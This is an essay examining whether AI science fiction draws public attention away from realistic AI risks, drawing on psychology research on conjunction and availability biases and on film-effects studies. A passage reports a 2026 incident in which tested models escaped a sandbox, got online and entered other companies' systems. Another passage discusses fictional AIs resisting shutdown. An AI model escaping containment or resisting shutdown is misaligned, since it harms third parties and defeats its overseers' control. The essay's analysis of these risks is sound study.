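# Does science fiction with specific warnings about AI draw public attention away from more realistic risks?

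## The claim and what its terms mean

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than computers. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and about a century later the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in a play in which mass-produced workers destroy their creators. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) follows the same cautionary tale through many films, up to the killer doll of *M3GAN*. Critics of these stories, including AI researchers who agree on little else, hold that the public learns from them to watch for one spectacular danger and so overlooks dangers that are more likely or worse.

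*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) are the usual example. In these films, the United States military hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which learns fast and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by starting a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with machines, some of them built to pass for people. A viewer who took the films as a guide to real AI would watch for a military system in charge of weapons, a sudden change to self-awareness, hostility, missiles and human-shaped robots.

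Facial recognition shows none of these signs. Cameras match faces in a crowd to names in a database, and a government uses the matches to track its citizens and restrict what they may do. The software isn't aware or hostile, and it fires no weapons. It does what its owner bought it to do, so there is no struggle for control. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, counts such tracking among the real and present harms of AI. Critics worry that someone who expects the danger to look like Skynet could live under those cameras for years without thinking of them as the AI danger.

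### What makes a warning narrow

A narrow cautionary story is a fictional warning about one danger that comes about in one way, with particular signs to watch for. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and three well-known stories differ in how narrow they are.

*The Terminator* and its sequel sit near the narrow end. They show one machine, Skynet, causing one catastrophe, and the sequel gives the exact time it becomes self-aware, 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August 1997. What people remember may be narrower still. The journalist Kelsey Piper, explaining on a podcast in 2021 why AI risk does not look much like *The Terminator*, described science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI gather, checked the films' dialogue and found no loathing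 in it. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the sequel because they are trying to shut it down. That motive is close to the one that worries many AI safety researchers, who fear that a capable system would remove whatever might stop it from reaching its goal. But a claim about public attention depends more on what audiences remember than on what the films contain.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is harder to classify. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of its crew, so here too a single machine turns lethal, but its motive is open to argument. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, blames conflicting orders: HAL must give the astronauts accurate information and also hide the purpose of their mission from them, a conflict that an early screenplay spelled out. In skluug's reading, HAL acts because the crew talk of shutting it down, which it sees as a danger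 to the mission. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* presents the killings as self-preservation. Each reading would lead an engineer to check a different part of a real machine, so viewers learn a less definite set of warning signs from this film than from *The Terminator*.

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is a still less typical example. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room, and a global Machine delivers air, food, medicine and conversation. People forget that humans built it and begin to worship it. The apparatus that repairs the Machine starts to fail, but nobody takes the complaints seriously, and by the time the faults become serious no one knows how to mend them. The Machine stops and civilisation collapses. Mechanical agents do drag back a man who escapes to the surface, but the Machine never becomes conscious or goes to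 war with humanity. The story is as narrow as the others in having one danger, dependence, and one ending, but its warning signs are much more general. Worsening service, lost skills and reverence for a tool could apply to a power grid or a bank's software as easily as to AI.

So a story can show a specific danger but give only vague warning signs. The claim that science fiction distracts people from more realistic risks is strongest when both the danger and the signs are specific, because only then does the audience have something definite to look for and be reassured by when it doesn't appear.

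### Attention, displacement and realistic risk

"Public attention" covers what people notice, think about and worry about, and also what the press, governments and funders spend time and money on. These two kinds of attention have different limits. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. This is hard to fault as a point about worry, since someone can fear both a rogue computer and a cloned voice on the telephone. Richards and colleagues argue largely from institutions. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. They add that individual attention is finite too, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Both sides may be right about their own kind of attention, since a committee with time for only one hearing has to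 choose a topic even if its members worry about several.

Displacement is a fall in attention to one danger caused by a rise in attention to another. Critics usually show less than this definition requires. Suppose newspapers run 200 articles about AI one year, 100 of them about biased decisions, and 600 the next year, 150 of them about bias. The share of articles about bias has fallen from a half to a quarter, but their number has grown by half. Stories about extinction displaced stories about bias only if the papers would otherwise have printed more than 150 articles about bias, and a simple count cannot show that. Attention to one danger can also increase attention to related ones. Richards and colleagues themselves grant that discussion of rogue superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and outside their control, could draw policymakers and the public towards AI safety,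 though they fear that such an emotive subject may backfire.

"Realistic" is the most ambiguous of the terms. Here, a realistic risk is one that deserves attention now because of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A risk can be high on one measure and low on the other. An asteroid strike is improbable but would be catastrophic, while wrongly refused loans are common but each harms only one household. Calling a risk unrealistic sometimes means that it will not happen and sometimes only that other things should come first. Writers on AI switch between these meanings, often without saying so.

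### Five steps

With the terms fixed, the claim comes apart into five steps.

1. Stories about AI reach many people and specify the signs of danger.
2. People use those stories to judge real AI.
3. Attention to the depicted danger displaces attention to other dangers.
4. The neglected dangers are likelier than the depicted one, or matter more.
5. People and institutions make worse decisions as a result.

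The claim is true only if all five steps hold. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole claim has about a 33% chance of being true. Many people who make the claim argue for only one or two of the steps and assume the rest.

Commentators disagree least about how far the stories reach. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023), Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias in AI, says, "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." But a film can be famous without anybody using it as evidence, and people who do may use it in unexpected ways. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* discusses a remark by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people "who saw Terminator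 too many times." Green used the film to dismiss its warning, and had plainly not been frightened into watching for an AI like Skynet.

In *followup on terminator*, which collects readers' replies to skluug's post, Aryeh Englander reports that most people easily separate the time travel and humanoid robots of the Terminator films from the core concern about AI, especially if someone points out the differences straight away. This is one person's experience of explaining AI risk, and Englander's listeners had someone to explain the differences, which cinema audiences don't. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* goes further and treats the films as useful. It argues that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, and that gripping scenes make the films powerful tools of communication. If so, people may well judge real AI by what they saw in the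 cinema and be better informed as a result.

Studies of audiences cannot settle whether the neglected dangers are more likely or more important than the fictional ones, because that is a question about AI. If machines like Skynet were the main danger, films about them would help by drawing attention away from lesser risks. Displacement also does not guarantee a bad decision. A voter may worry about killer robots and still support the same privacy law as before.

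Some complaints about AI fiction fall outside these steps. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, the novelist L. R. Lam worries that sentient machines in fiction lead people to think chatbots are more than they are, and to trust their answers without checking. That would be a mistake about what AI is, and it could happen without one danger drawing attention away from another. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in the same article that science fiction is not to blame. World Literature Today's essayist suspects that the stories thrill far more than they warn, and that technologists have kept the excitement and dismissed the danger. On that view, *The Terminator* didn't get anyone to watch for signs of danger.

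### Two versions of the charge

People who make the charge fall into two camps, and they disagree about what the public ought to be looking at.

One camp wants attention on immediate harms, the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as fraud, biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Its best-known statements date from 2023, when ChatGPT was new and warnings about AI were in the news. In March an open letter called for a pause in AI development. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also warned of the technology's dangers, and at the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to Hinton that it was important to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's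 problems. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Richards and colleagues open their *Noema* essay by calling the rise of a superintelligence that threatens extinction "a well-known Hollywood plotline". They argue that treating this threat as a global priority necessarily diverts attention and resources from cybersecurity, privacy, biased decision-making systems, misuse by authoritarian governments, and AI's effects on workers. They also claim that prioritizing extinction may impair work on known harms, whereas work on extinction would not suffer comparably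 if known harms came first. They want existential risk taken off the list of global priorities that includes climate change and pandemics, but they do not ask for research on it to stop.

*Nature* and *Noema* objected mainly to scientists and open letters. They argued for the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI destroying humanity lowers concern about the harm AI does now. This could be true even if films played no part. To hold fiction responsible, a critic must also show that the talk took hold because audiences already knew the plot. *Don't Fear the Terminator* comes closer to blaming the stories themselves. It names Skynet and HAL, calls machine takeover a trope that has almost become a natural law of science fiction, and says that worry about "the Terminator scenario" distracts from AI weapons, disrupted labour markets and growing inequality. More recently, Ingram's *Are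 we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* discussed Skynet alongside mass surveillance of American citizens.

The other camp fears superintelligence and thinks films have given people the wrong picture of the danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, complains of news stories illustrated with an armed, evil-looking robot. Its article *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* finds three misconceptions in that picture, namely that the danger requires consciousness, malice and robots. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would need "merely an internet connection", through which it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders or pay people to work for it without their knowing. It could do harm without hating anyone, just as people building a dam can flood an anthill without hating the ants. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the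 institute, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also prominent in this camp, warned in a 2007 essay against treating invented events as though they had been observed.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the kind of trouble this camp thinks the films leave out. According to Rojas, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited software flaws, got online and entered the systems of other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. OpenAI named persistence as a contributing factor, because some agents tried increasingly risky ways to finish a task they apparently could not solve, while others gave up.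 Films also show machines escaping human control, but in this account no machine becomes conscious or hateful, and there are no missiles or robots.

Forecasts from this camp resemble films more than the complaint suggests. In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that surprises its creators and swiftly overpowers humanity, and describes a more gradual failure instead. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such wording leads readers to think no robot armies are involved, and Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second half of the forecast. Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that a vivid story about one AI risk, even a carefully reasoned one, can stick in a reader's mind as the main or only thing to worry about, which would mean that a forecast can narrow readers' attention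 as much as a film can.

Both camps argue that attention is being drawn away from more realistic risks, but they disagree about which risks those are. Richards and colleagues, writing in *Noema*, consider it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence with no body and no malice would kill everyone in pursuit of some other goal, and they want regulators to focus on documented harms instead. The Future of Life Institute considers that scenario the real danger and thinks pictures of robots obscure it. The institute also lists job automation and autonomous weapons among the questions worth debating, but it most wants people to understand the superintelligence scenario.

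The same finding can therefore count for one camp and against the other. If people left a showing of *The Terminator* more afraid of extinction and less concerned about biased software, that would be the distraction *Nature*'s editors describe. If Piper is right, the film would instead make the whole subject look ridiculous and lower fear of extinction and related risks. And if the fear did rise, the Future of Life Institute would still want to know whether the audience had come to fear a computer with an internet connection or an armed robot.

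## How a specific story can hide the dangers it leaves out

Hardly anyone takes *The Terminator* for a forecast, so critics who blame the film for hiding real dangers have to explain how a story that people don't believe can change what they notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an explanation in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argues that people can treat invented events as observations and generalise from them without believing that the events happened or ever will.

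### One line through the future

A forecaster who doesn't know how AI might cause harm can spread the probability over many possibilities and reserve some for those nobody has thought of, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, is armed with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%). Readers wouldn't enjoy a whole novel written like that, so even a writer who has thought carefully about the future must leave most of that thinking out.

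Writers also have reasons to prefer some plots to others. In *Existential Risks* (2002), which Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom pointed out that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. If films shape people's sense of what is realistic, Bostrom reasoned, people will overrate dangers that make good stories and dismiss boring ones as far-fetched. He called this "good-story bias" and offered it as a supposition, describing research on risk perception as "rather messy" in the same passage.

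A film's title becomes a label for everything in it. "Terminator" stands for a military computer, sudden self-awareness, nuclear war, human-shaped robots and a long resistance, and people who use the word rarely say which of these they mean. The film's assumptions therefore seem to be either all true or all false. A listener who finds the robots silly may also reject the idea that a capable AI would resist being switched off, even though that idea doesn't depend on robots.

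Yudkowsky next argues that nearly all the effort in forecasting goes into finding which possibilities are worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work and let screenwriters choose the possibility. Yudkowsky measures the work in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A scenario so specific that it starts with odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰ needs 98 bits to reach odds of one to four, at which point it deserves serious thought. Five more bits bring the odds to eight to one in its favour.

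Arguing against a film doesn't draw attention to the dangers it leaves out. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and either answer keeps the conversation on the two films. People then discuss who would win the war between humans and machines, and don't get to how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

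The last premise explains why a story can influence people who don't believe it. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the day in 1997 when Skynet was supposed to wake up. Yet when someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", a listener may reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case. Yudkowsky admits to having done the same. In one discussion, somebody cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that linking brains to computers would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the character was not real.

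Most of the evidence in the essay comes from conversations like these, which show that films come up when people talk about AI but not how much they change anyone's judgement. Yudkowsky also cites experiments in which a glimpse of a single word changed people's estimates, but his inference that a two-hour film must do more damage is a guess. He accepts that a novelist's choices can be weak evidence of what the novelist expects, so readers can reasonably learn something from a well-informed writer. They go wrong when they give an invented event the same weight as an observed one.

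### Why detail misleads

Adding a detail to a scenario either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, and the second number is never more than 1.

A story's probability can fall quickly as it gains details. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe this century. If there is a 30% chance that such a system belongs to the military, the probability of both is 3%. If that system has a 30% chance of using nuclear weapons, the probability falls to 0.9%. If it then has a 10% chance of hunting the survivors with human-shaped robots, the complete plot has a probability of 0.09%, less than one in a thousand.

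On these figures, the film's plot accounts for less than a hundredth of the danger. Someone who became certain it would never happen should lower their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 10% to about 9.9%. But people who decide the film is nonsense may well feel they have dealt with the whole subject of AI risk.

People's intuitions often violate the multiplication rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second figure should have been lower, because relations are suspended in every case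 where both events happen. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Canadian students made it too, giving a probability of 2.2% to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

The invasion and the earthquake raised the estimates because each supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman checked this with a question about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, 58% of students wrongly chose the second. When the question concerned two unrelated men, one with the heart attack and the other over 55, the proportion who made this error fell to 29%. Heart attacks are more common in older people, and this link makes the longer description seem more likely. Film plots also link their events. Skynet's operators panic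 and try to switch it off, so it attacks them. Each added step makes the story easier to accept, even though it makes that exact sequence of events less probable.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none could have caught the error by comparing the two. Yudkowsky argues in a companion essay, *Burdensome Details* (2007), that their only defence was to be suspicious of the word "and" and to ask how anyone could know each detail. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to sign a treaty, a reader should ask how the futurist knows it will be China.

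Tversky and Kahneman describe another distortion that bears more directly on neglected dangers. When people use scenarios to judge probability, they tend to rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many separate and individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Harm from AI that could arise in dozens of unrelated ways, each improbable, is therefore easy to underrate. It also makes a poor plot, because a screenwriter needs a chain of steps. Tversky and Kahneman still recommend scenarios for stimulating the imagination and for showing that something could happen at all.

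However, detail doesn't always persuade. When people were told about Bill, a man who might be expected to dislike music, they judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half on its own, because the two halves clash. A film's details can also clash with what the audience believes about the world, as time travel does in *The Terminator*. Plausibly linked details would therefore make the depicted danger seem too likely, while an absurd one could discredit everything that people group under the same label.

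### Imagining an event

Yudkowsky's premise that films come to mind like historical cases draws on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it by asking people whether certain letters appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. People tended to say first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but the letters were more common in third place. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated the task with about 2,900 people and found the same tendency.

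People can usually judge how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but drama also makes an event easy to recall. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that American students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. They suggest that a vivid film such as *Jaws* could seriously distort judgements of risk in the same way, but they did not test any films.

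Slovic and colleagues found that two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. The causes of death that readers overestimated were broadly the ones the papers covered most. The researchers warn that editors could instead be printing what readers already care about. The same caution applies to cinema, because studios also make films about things that already frighten people.

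What people remember can also limit what they prepare for. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates, a geographer who studied people living on flood plains in the 1960s. Kates found that the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about, and that they had trouble conceiving of floods that had never happened. A film might limit people's imagination in a similar way if they draw on it as they would a past event.

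Watching a film, though, is closer to imagining an event than to experiencing one, so experiments on imagination offer a better parallel. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the result they imagined made no further difference, so picturing the event seems to have been enough.

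In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but there was no such effect on their predictions of its win-loss record.

The effect can extend to behaviour. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had people imagine catching a disease whose symptoms were either easy or difficult to picture. People who imagined the easy symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease, and people who struggled to imagine the difficult ones thought themselves less likely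 to.

The dangers that films leave out can be harder to picture than a robot with a gun. One example is a formula that turns down slightly too many loan applicants from one district. Each refusal looks ordinary, and the pattern shows up only in statistics. If the finding about disease also holds for AI, telling people to imagine the biased formula might even make it seem less likely to them.

Films arouse emotion, and people often see the same ones several times. In a later study, *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effects of both emotion and repetition. They had 30 students imagine future encounters, each involving a person, a place and an object from the students' own lives. The students imagined some encounters once and others four times, then rated how plausible each encounter was on a scale from 1 to 5.

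Repetition raised the average plausibility rating of unpleasant encounters from 2.27 to 2.77 and of pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81. The change for neutral encounters, from 2.66 to 2.79, was too small to distinguish from chance. Emotional events started out seeming less plausible than neutral ones, and repetition brought them to about the same level. Students whose ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in how easy the events were to imagine, how detailed they were and especially how arousing they were.

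All of these people imagined something that could plausibly happen to them or their country within a few years. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) conclude that people believe more strongly in an imagined event the better it fits what they know about their own lives. A telephone call from a cloned voice fits almost anyone's life better than a war against Skynet does. This suggests that a viewer might find the war vivid and still not expect it to happen. However, the researchers also note that belief is associated with familiarity and vivid imagery, which a famous film does supply.

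### Branches missing from a fault tree

The imagination experiments show how depicting a danger could make it seem more likely, but they provide little evidence about the dangers left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied omission directly in *Fault Trees*, using a problem unrelated to AI or fiction.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to assess, for example, how radioactive material might escape from buried waste. The experimenters drew one for a car that won't start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh covered "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each branch.

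Of the college students, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. In the instructions, the experimenters told all of them that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the failures on those branches should have moved to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed .195 of failures to the starting system, .144 to the ignition, .051 to mischief and .078 to other problems, a total of .468. Students who saw the first pruned tree should therefore have attributed .468 to "all other problems", but they attributed only .140. Instead, the battery's share rose from .264 to .432 and the fuel system's from .193 to .309.

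The full tree can be used to calculate what these students would have answered if they had forgotten the missing branches completely. In it, the categories that remained after pruning had a combined share of .611. Dividing each category's share by .611, so that the shares fill the whole tree, gives .432 for the battery, exactly the students' figure, and .128 for other problems, close to their .140. The table shows the same comparison for the other pruned tree and for a group of professional mechanics.

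| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people forgot the missing branches | "Other" as people judged it | "Other" if people allowed for every missing branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | .078 | .128 | .140 | .468 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | .078 | .167 | .227 | .611 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | .060 | .097 | .215 | .441 |

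The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else, though the mechanics did a little better than that implies. On a scale from forgetting the omitted problems entirely to allowing for them fully, the mechanics' answer was about a third of the way along, while the answer from students who saw the same pruned tree was only about 4% of the way. Experience seems to have helped, but the mechanics still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had, and the sample was small.

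A second study reproduced the result and added one that matters more for AI. People who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. In the first task, the shares had to add up to 100, so whatever the missing branches lost had to go to something else on the page. The estimate of the total had no such limit but still fell, which means people were not considering some of the missing causes at all.

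The following hypothetical example applies the same arithmetic to AI, using invented numbers. Suppose people with a full list of dangers would attribute 20 of every 100 cases of serious harm from AI to machines that escape control, 20 to AI weapons, 20 to fraud, 15 to biased decisions, 15 to surveillance and 10 to everything else. Films have taught a second group to think only of escaping machines and weapons. If this group allowed for the dangers missing from their list, they would put 60 cases under "everything else". If they forgot those dangers, as the students nearly did, they would put 20 cases under "everything else" and 40 under each of the two film dangers, which is double the first group's estimate for each, without any new evidence about them.

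The second study suggests that these people might also underestimate the total amount of harm. This should trouble both camps of critics. Some want attention on immediate harms such as fraud and surveillance, which would be lumped into a small remainder. Others fear a superintelligence that works quietly through the internet, which people would also overlook if "machines that escape control" made them think only of armed robots.

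In the 1978 paper, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch of the tree more total weight when it was split into two. *The Terminator* and its sequel divide one danger among missiles, robots and machines disguised as people, which by analogy might lead viewers to give it more weight. However, adding detail to the tree had only small effects in the study, so the amount of detail in a film may matter less than which dangers it includes.

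### From a diagram to a film

People expect a diagram of car faults to cover the important ones, but they don't expect a film to cover all the important dangers. This is an obvious reason to doubt that the result applies to films. How much this difference matters depends on why people overlooked the missing branches, and psychologists have proposed several explanations.

If the students trusted the experimenters to have listed everything important, we can learn little about fiction from the result. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They also tested two other explanations, that people were unsure which category a fault belonged to and that the diagram affected which causes they could think of. They concluded that the last of these, biased availability, is a broad threat to estimates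 of likelihood, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes adds to it. This supports applying the result to films, because a film can bring some dangers to mind more easily than others even if nobody mistakes it for a complete list.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such judgements that leads to a similar conclusion. On this account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is the support for A divided by the total support for A and B. Spelling out what a vague description includes usually increases its support.

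Suppose, again only for illustration, that "a machine turns on its makers" has 4 units of support and "some other serious harm from AI" also has 4. A person choosing between them gives the rebellion a probability of 4/8, or 50%. If someone replaces the vague phrase with "fraud, biased decisions or surveillance", and each of these has 4 units, the rebellion's probability drops to 4/16, or 25%. The person has learned nothing new about machines or their makers. A film has the opposite effect when it shows the rebellion in detail and leaves the other harms vague.

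Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, give an explanation that depends more on the form of the task. They propose that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. With seven categories on the chart, each starts at about 14%, so "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the first pruned tree start at a combined 57%. With only four categories, "all other problems" starts at 25%, although it has to cover the same faults. Fox and Clemen found that the bias weakened as people knew more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

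Films don't give their audiences a list of categories, so this explanation makes it harder to extend the result to them. But it fits Yudkowsky's complaint about the question "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" rather well. A person who began by giving the two answers equal probability would start at 50% for an extremely specific scenario. They would surely adjust downwards, but perhaps not far enough. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the general idea that how a question divides up the possibilities affects the answer. It also found that the effect varied with the context more than expected.

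Spelling out possibilities can backfire. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing the particular forms an event could take often made the event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of those forms easily. The longer description was harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. A critic who lists ten neglected harms of AI for an audience that already knows them might therefore make that audience less worried, so offering several scenarios in place of one may not always help.

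Even where the fault tree result does apply, it shows something slightly different from what many critics claim. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) argues that Skynet holds people's attention for reasons unrelated to evidence, and that it tends to displace concern about lost jobs and the environmental harm of AI. This displacement argument assumes that people have a limited amount of worry, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. The students in the fault tree study neglected the ignition because nothing on the page reminded them of it, not because they were busy worrying about the battery. One more line on the diagram would have brought it back to mind.

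The experiment also compared a partial list with a full one. People who have never seen *The Terminator* don't have a full list of AI's dangers in mind either, and may have no list at all. They might think of fraud and biased decisions no more often than fans of the films do, and might be less willing to listen when somebody brings them up. To find out whether watching the film makes people overlook other dangers, researchers would have to compare people who have watched it with similar people who haven't, as a few experiments with AI films and images have tried to do.

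## What films and novels about AI do to people's opinions

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested what people learn about real robots from a film about a friendly one. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two little-known science fiction films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia makes friends with his service robot. In the comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, three journalists set out to interview the inventor of a time machine.

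The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of what a service robot could do for elderly people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored a point higher than the others, and the gap was still 0.97 when they answered again online about two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot, with a difference of 0.16 of a point just after the film and 0.12 later. Both differences could easily be due to chance, although an experiment with so few students could have missed a real difference of half a point.

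Students with a clearer idea of the robots also tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues interpret this as an indirect effect of the film. But they randomised only the film, so these correlations could reflect pre-existing differences between the students.

The film did leave a clear and lasting picture of a technology, as critics say *The Terminator* does. But the researchers asked only about robots like the one on screen, so they didn't test the critics' further claim that viewers carry the picture over to AI that looks nothing like it, such as facial recognition. The researchers also acknowledge that a story about dangerous machines might have given more negative results.

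Viewers may also learn less from more fantastic stories. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read fiction and then used information from it, including false information, to answer quiz questions about the real world. A later experiment found that readers did this less when the story had a fantastic setting. On that evidence, a film about a robot assassin from the future should teach people less than a realistic drama with the same message.

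Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories lowered people's trust in politics or their belief that they can influence it, although conventional wisdom held that such stories did both.

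Stories about a person's own life may have more influence than stories about strangers. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system that helped people write about how a remote policy risk, such as an attack on satellites, could affect them. The risks felt closer to them afterwards, which fits the earlier finding that people believe more strongly in imagined events that suit their own lives. The effect on attitudes was less consistent. In the second study, attitudes moved about half a standard deviation further than among people who read an ordinary short scenario, but the first study showed no clear difference.

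### Reminding people of killer robots

Many researchers remind people of films they already know instead of showing them one. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, did this in an experiment published in 2018. They describe it on Good Authority, a politics site, in reply to a newspaper article by Ed Finn, who had called stories about rogue machines a dangerous way to think about AI.

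Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They tested whether calling these weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. If films shape people's judgement by coming easily to mind, people asked about them first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

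In the sample as a whole, neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that calling a proposed ban the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it.

However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is weak evidence about films, because people choose what to watch, and whatever makes someone a fan might also make them dislike such weapons. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers randomized it. Reminding fans of the films seems to have changed their answers. But this happened only among the most devoted viewers, and a finding about a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one about the whole.

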